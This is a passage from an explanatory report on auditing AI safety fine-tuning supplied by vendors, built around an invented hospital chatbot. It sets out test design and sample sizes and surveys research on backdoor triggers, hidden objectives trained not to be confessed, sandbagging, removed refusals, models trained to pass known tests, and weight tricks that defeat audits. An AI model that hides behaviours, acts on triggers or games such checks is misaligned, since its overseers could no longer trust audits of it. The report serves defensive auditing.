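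Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could re-rate a random tenth of the auditor's sample, without the auditor knowing which tenth. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because two honest specialists' ratings of a reply to a suicidal patient can differ much more than two instruments' readings of smoke. Gujarat's plants also answered to a regulator that could punish them for exceeding a legal limit. No regulator sets a comparable limit for most safety training, so even truthful audits may change little unless clients are willing to reject a delivery because of them.

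## Auditing the trained model

A vendor can refuse to open its records, but it still has to supply a working model, which anyone with access can test. Tests can show that the client's version refuses fewer requests than the vendor's standard one. An auditor who also has the model's weights can look for traces of what its makers trained it on. Researchers have become fairly good at detecting additions to a model, such as a secret objective, but they are much worse at noticing that safety training is missing.

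### Turning rules into prompts

A behavioural test starts from a written rule, such as the invented hospital's loosened rule, which lets the model answer questions about dangerous doses unless the person mentions wanting to die. The auditor writes some prompts that the model should answer and others that fall under the exception. For example, a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, and someone else asks about an adult dose after remarking that their family would be better off without them. The model over-refuses if it turns the parent away, and it breaks the rule if it gives the other person a number of tablets instead of a helpline.

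The supplier's standard version and the client's version then answer the same prompts, and the auditor marks both against one specification. Marking each version against its own guidelines would hide a loosened rule. The results should show correct refusals and false refusals separately for each category.

This takes more prompts than one might expect. Suppose the standard version correctly refuses p₁ = 95% of the harmful prompts in a category and the client's version refuses p₂ = 90%. That doubles the share of harmful requests that get an answer, from 5% to 10%. If p̄ is the average of the two rates, the number of prompts that each version must answer is

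$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 435$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally safe versions will look different only one time in twenty. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. A bigger fall is much easier to detect, and 76 prompts would be enough if the client's version refused only 80% of them.

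The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Since both versions answer the same prompts, the auditor can instead count the prompts where their results differ. If the client's version newly fails on 6% of the prompts and newly passes on 1%, about 218 prompts are enough.

Testing several categories requires more prompts. An auditor who tests five categories at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 1% level for each category reduces this to about 5%, but raises the basic requirement from 435 prompts per category to 647, or 3,235 for all five. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. As with training examples, near-copies should count only once.

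### How well models follow published rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ran tests like this on 16 models from six developers, using the developers' public specifications. One AI model turned each rule into scenarios and then into prompts, the tested model answered them, and another model judged whether each answer followed the rule. When a developer's own model did the judging, Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

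Google's figure is hard to interpret because the rules came from a 2022 paper about a research chatbot called Sparrow, not from Google's policy for Gemini. None of the percentages measures everyday use, since Ahmed and colleagues deliberately included prompts likely to cause violations. They used 20 prompts per rule, which gives a reasonable average over a whole specification, but for a single rule would reliably reveal only a drop as large as 95% to about 60%.

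The judges also made mistakes. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the model to offer a disclaimer and generic safety advice. Several models gave CPR instructions instead, and the judges marked them down for it, although CPR might save the person.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two good things, such as doing what the user asks and being honest. On 1,000 random requests, all five OpenAI models they tested complied with OpenAI's *Model Spec* 76% of the time. This fell to 18% on 1,000 requests where the five models' answers diverged strongly. All five failed together on 5% of those requests, and the researchers traced many such failures to contradictions or ambiguities in the *Model Spec*. An auditor who finds that both versions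 of a model break a rule should therefore check whether it is possible to follow the rule.

The three AI judges in that study agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, and judging errors can greatly increase the sample size an audit needs. If a judge passes 20% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, a real fall from 95% to 90% will look like a fall from 86.5% to 83%, and detecting it will take about 1,650 prompts per version instead of 435. Having specialists check a sample of the verdicts, and improving the judge where it goes wrong, may well be cheaper than writing another 1,200 prompts.

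OpenAI has since published its own tests for the *Model Spec*, along with a dataset. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) cites both. They should save auditors some work, but a vendor can read them too. The models in the 2025 studies are all old now, and their successors may follow the rules better.

### Separating training from filters and instructions

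A refusal may come from a runtime filter or the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer places before every conversation, rather than from training. To isolate the effect of training, the auditor needs direct access to both versions of the model with no system prompt and with the filters off or set to label content without blocking it. The auditor then repeats the test with the client's normal settings.

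Here are some invented results for the hospital, showing the share of harmful prompts that each model correctly refuses:

| Version | Model alone | With the hospital's filter and system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's standard model | 95% | 98% |
| Hospital's model | 90% | 97% |

The refusal rate of the hospital's trained model has fallen by five percentage points, but the filter makes up most of the difference, so the finished product's rate has fallen by only one. An auditor who tested only the finished product would need about 3,800 prompts per version to detect that change. The hospital might reasonably say that its patients are nearly as safe as before. They would be less safe if somebody later loosened the filter, which takes a few minutes, while retraining the model takes much longer.

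If the supplier won't provide the model without its filters, auditors can use the labels that some services attach to each response to see which refusals came from a filter. The labels are only a partial substitute, because when a filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, nobody learns how the model would have answered.

The auditor also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Ahmed and colleagues cite audits that found providers may serve compressed versions of their models without telling customers. If the client runs the model itself, comparing hashes of the tested and deployed weights would settle this. For a rented model, the client mostly has to trust the supplier or test the live service.

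### Automated auditors

Writing thousands of prompts by hand is slow, and a fixed list may miss the one subject on which a model has changed. An AI agent can instead choose each question based on what it has already found. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent received the fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It could read or summarise the data, question both models, run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, and write code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

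The researchers tested the auditing agent on eight models fine-tuned with attacks from the research literature and five fine-tuned normally, running 20 audits on each. The attacks were hard to spot because each training example looked harmless on its own. One attack taught the model a secret code. The agent worked out the code from three examples, used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb, and got a harmful answer from the fine-tuned one.

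With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of the five ordinary models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. When Egler and colleagues removed only the agent's ability to run code, detection fell to 4.2% at the 1% rate, but at a 5% rate the two setups were nearly equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%. One or two unusual audits probably caused most of the gap at the 1% rate.

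Even if the false positive rate really is 1%, many of the agent's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes 1,000 models for clients and 20 of them are malicious. The agent would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

Detection was much worse without the dataset, which a secretive vendor would withhold. At the 1% false-positive rate, an agent that could only question the two models detected 1.4% of the attacks, and one that could only run the standard prompts detected 19.4%.

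The study's definition of an error also doesn't suit a client like the hospital, which worries about dilution through fine-tuning. Some of the ordinary models had lost some safety behaviour. One, fine-tuned on Kashmiri, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. The agent often noticed such losses and gave a high risk score. These scores counted as false positives because nobody had attacked the models, but the hospital would count them as successes. So the agent can detect dilution at least sometimes, but the published rates don't show how often.

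### Searching for a hidden objective

Egler and colleagues took the idea from an exercise with human auditors. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different access to the model then tried to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded.

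This is encouraging evidence that a determined team can discover what a model's training rewarded. However, the teams knew there was something to find, while the hospital's auditor doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Marks and colleagues had also put the objective into the model themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which the auditors could only talk to the models, which wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately performed below their ability. That seems closer to the problem of missing safety training, since in both cases the auditor has to notice that a model isn't doing something it otherwise would.

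Sheshadri and colleagues then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with an AI agent in place of the teams. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. When the agent could only chat with a model, its ten guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had another AI model write many different opening passages for the tested model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internal state helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%.

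One of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools could be useful for auditing vendors. It has the model write the user's next message instead of an answer, and that message tends to resemble the ones in the model's training data. One model they trained gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. An agent that chatted with it rarely discovered this. With the tool, the model repeatedly produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained.

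An auditor might try the same thing on the hospital's chatbot and count how many of the invented patients mention self-harm, drugs or violence at home. If none of several thousand mentioned violence at home, the auditor would have reason to ask the vendor about that category. This would be weak evidence that the training data lacked such examples, because a model can learn from examples without reproducing them.

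All 14 behaviours are things a model does, and none is a missing refusal. Every model in the collection also has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

With the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, an auditor can measure what changed inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both models 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and computed

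$$\delta = \text{average of } \left(h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here h is the model's internal state about halfway through its layers, measured at each of the first five tokens of a text. The researchers translated δ into words. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's state while it was writing, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught. For one model that had learned false facts about baking, the translation included "Culinary", and with the multiple of δ added, the model answered a request for a joke about a quantum physicist with a cake recipe.

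An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions named the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. But the method works only when the fine-tuning data is narrow. Once Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer name the subject reliably. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method might therefore detect that the hospital's model was fine-tuned on appointment calls, but it would probably reveal little about safety examples that made up 5% of a varied dataset.

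Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compare only the weights, so the auditor never has to run the suspect model. They first fine-tune copies of the original on known data. Some copies learn to comply with harmful requests, others learn to refuse them, and others learn ordinary skills such as mathematics. They then describe the suspect's change in weights, Δ, as a mixture:

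$$\Delta \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N \qquad\qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

μ_C is the average change from learning to comply, and μ_N is the average change from learning to refuse and learning ordinary skills, weighted equally. γ_C and γ_N are the amounts of each that fit best. If γ_C is 0.2 and γ_N is 0.6, the score s is 0.25. A higher score indicates a larger share of harmful examples, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful. In tests on four models, ranking the fine-tuned copies by score put them in almost exactly the right order, with rank correlations of about 0.99.

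They also trained pairs of models on identical prompts but different answers, so that one model complied and the other refused. The score separated the two kinds well, so it reflects what a model learned to do, not just whether its training data contained alarming prompts. An auditor could use it to check whether a vendor had trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough, which is practical for a small model.

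However, the score can't detect a vendor that merely left out the refusals, because the change in weights would resemble ordinary skills training, which is half of the "not harmful" reference. Bao and colleagues also tried separate references for refusal training and skills training. That version was somewhat less accurate at finding harmful training, but it might be a better starting point for measuring how much refusal training a model had received.

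*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found another limit. The researchers trained a small model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the word "BadMagic", and trained a control model on the same prompts to refuse every time. When they translated the main changes in the weights into words, terms related to refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", ranked among the first hundred of about 72,600 for both models. The comparison showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened them. An auditor who treated those words as proof of tampering would have wrongly flagged the control model, which had been trained only to refuse.

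### Scanning for refusals that are not there

Two recent tools look for missing refusals directly. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gives a model pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. Safety training usually makes the model's internal states for the two kinds of request quite different. The scan measures how far apart they are:

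$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{average for harmful requests} - \text{average for harmless requests}}{\text{typical spread within each group}}$$

A model passes the scan if its separation is above 3.5. The official Llama 3.1 8B chatbot scored 5.67, and the raw model, before chat and safety training, scored 0.69. This is the clearest demonstration that a scan can detect missing safety training, at least when all of it is missing. The scan takes less than a minute and doesn't need the original model for comparison. It would probably have caught a vendor that mistakenly started from a raw model, as the makers of some Llama derivatives in Han and Takahashi's study seem to have done.

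The scan is much less dependable in between. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly, and the margin of error for most of its measurements crossed the pass mark. It missed DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 5.45 but complied with 97% of harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests how this can happen. In that study, the model's internal refusal signal was still present after harmless fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. A scan of the middle layers could therefore find an intact refusal signal in a model that no longer refuses. If fine-tuning usually erodes safety this way, these scans will often miss the damage, and testing the model with harmful requests will work better.

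*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines a similar measurement with a check on the weights, because edits that remove refusals tend to change the weights mainly in one direction. The method caught 53 of 57 models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged about 14% of 37 harmless modifications. It requires a trusted copy of the original model. If the vendor supplies an already stripped model as the "original", the comparison finds hardly any change and the audit fails.

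None of these results covers the hospital's order, in which the vendor supplied four categories of safety examples instead of five, leaving out domestic violence. A partial gap like this is harder to find than an added behaviour because the useful comparison is with a model trained on all five categories, and nobody trained one. Comparing the finished model with the original shows what the fine-tuning changed, which may not include how the model responds to domestic violence.

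An auditor could fine-tune several copies of the original model on the full order and several on the order without domestic violence, then check which group the delivered model resembles in its answers and weights. This is feasible for a small model if the auditor has the data or can produce a good imitation. But this method is only a suggestion, and it would be simpler for the hospital to ask the chatbot 435 questions about violence at home.

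### Models that behave well when tested

A vendor that knows the test prompts can train the model to handle them. Messenger notes that models can learn to refuse the prompts in a standard test while complying with new ones. This can happen without bad intent, since a vendor might add a published test to its training data because the client cares about the score. The auditor can check by writing new prompts that test the same rules. If the client's version refuses 95% of the published prompts and 85% of the new ones, while the standard version refuses 95% of both, the client version's score on the published prompts is misleading. This is why the US government's right to run its own assessments without showing suppliers the tests is valuable.

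Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. Qi and colleagues also showed that a model can behave well in ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Their "BadMagic" model complied with 95% of harmful requests that contained its trigger and with none that didn't, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions without finding anything wrong.

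Looking inside the model helps, but a vendor can hide things there too. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales whenever a prompt contained a certain code. A comparison of its outputs with the original model's on ordinary text ranked a whale-related word first. After they trained the model to avoid such words when the code was absent, the highest-ranked one fell to 8,582nd place. Their best comparison of the models' weights still ranked a whale-related word first. But they could defeat the weight comparisons by rearranging parts of the model without changing its answers, and no single method withstood both tricks. Hurtado likewise trained a model to pass the two-part check while giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts in a test.

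A vendor that only wants to save money has little reason to add secret triggers, since they take extra work and it could simply write fewer safety examples. An auditor looking for this kind of dilution should therefore worry more about vendors training on known prompts. A client that suspects sabotage should also have someone examine the weights.

### What a test cannot say about the cause

If the tests find that correct refusals about self-harm have fallen from 95% to 90%, the model's answers alone would not show whether the hospital had asked for a looser rule, the vendor's reviewers had rushed, or the later training on appointment calls had accidentally caused the drop.

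Keeping a copy of the model from every stage helps narrow down the cause. If the copy saved before training on the appointment calls still refuses 95%, the fall is due to fine-tuning erosion. If that copy already refuses only 90%, the cause lies in the original order, and an auditor needs the specification, the data and the correspondence to tell whether the client or the vendor was responsible. An auditor will therefore usually want one method from the upper half of this table, which covers records and data, and one from the lower half, which covers the model.

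| Method | Access it needs | Cause of dilution it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions of the guidelines and reading the correspondence | Documents from client and vendor | Requested reduction | Misses requirements that were low from the start |
| Counting examples and having specialists re-rate a sample | Delivered data and guidelines | Delivery shortfall, or a requested change in coverage | Specialists disagree, and rare faults need large samples |
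| Checking payments and task times | Both parties' accounts and logs | Delivery shortfall, or a client's cut in review | Timestamps alone don't show who decided |
| Inferring rules from ratings | The ratings and the rated answers | A looser rule in practice, from either party | Misses narrow rules |
| Proof of training data | A commitment before training, then checkpoints or a cryptographic proof | Delivery shortfall, if examples never entered training | Doesn't show that the examples were good |
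| Behavioural tests against a specification | Use of both versions, ideally without filters | Any cause that changes answers; erosion, if copies exist from each stage | Vendors can train for known prompts |
| Auditing agents | Both models and preferably the fine-tuning data | Harmful fine-tuning and some erosion | Detects few attacks without the data |
| Scans for missing refusals | Weights, and for some scans a trusted original | Wholesale removal or absence of safety training, whoever caused it | Can miss models that keep the internal signal but no longer refuse |
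| Before-and-after comparison of internals | Weights of both models | Training to comply with harmful requests, or the subject of narrow fine-tuning | No demonstration yet that it finds one missing category |
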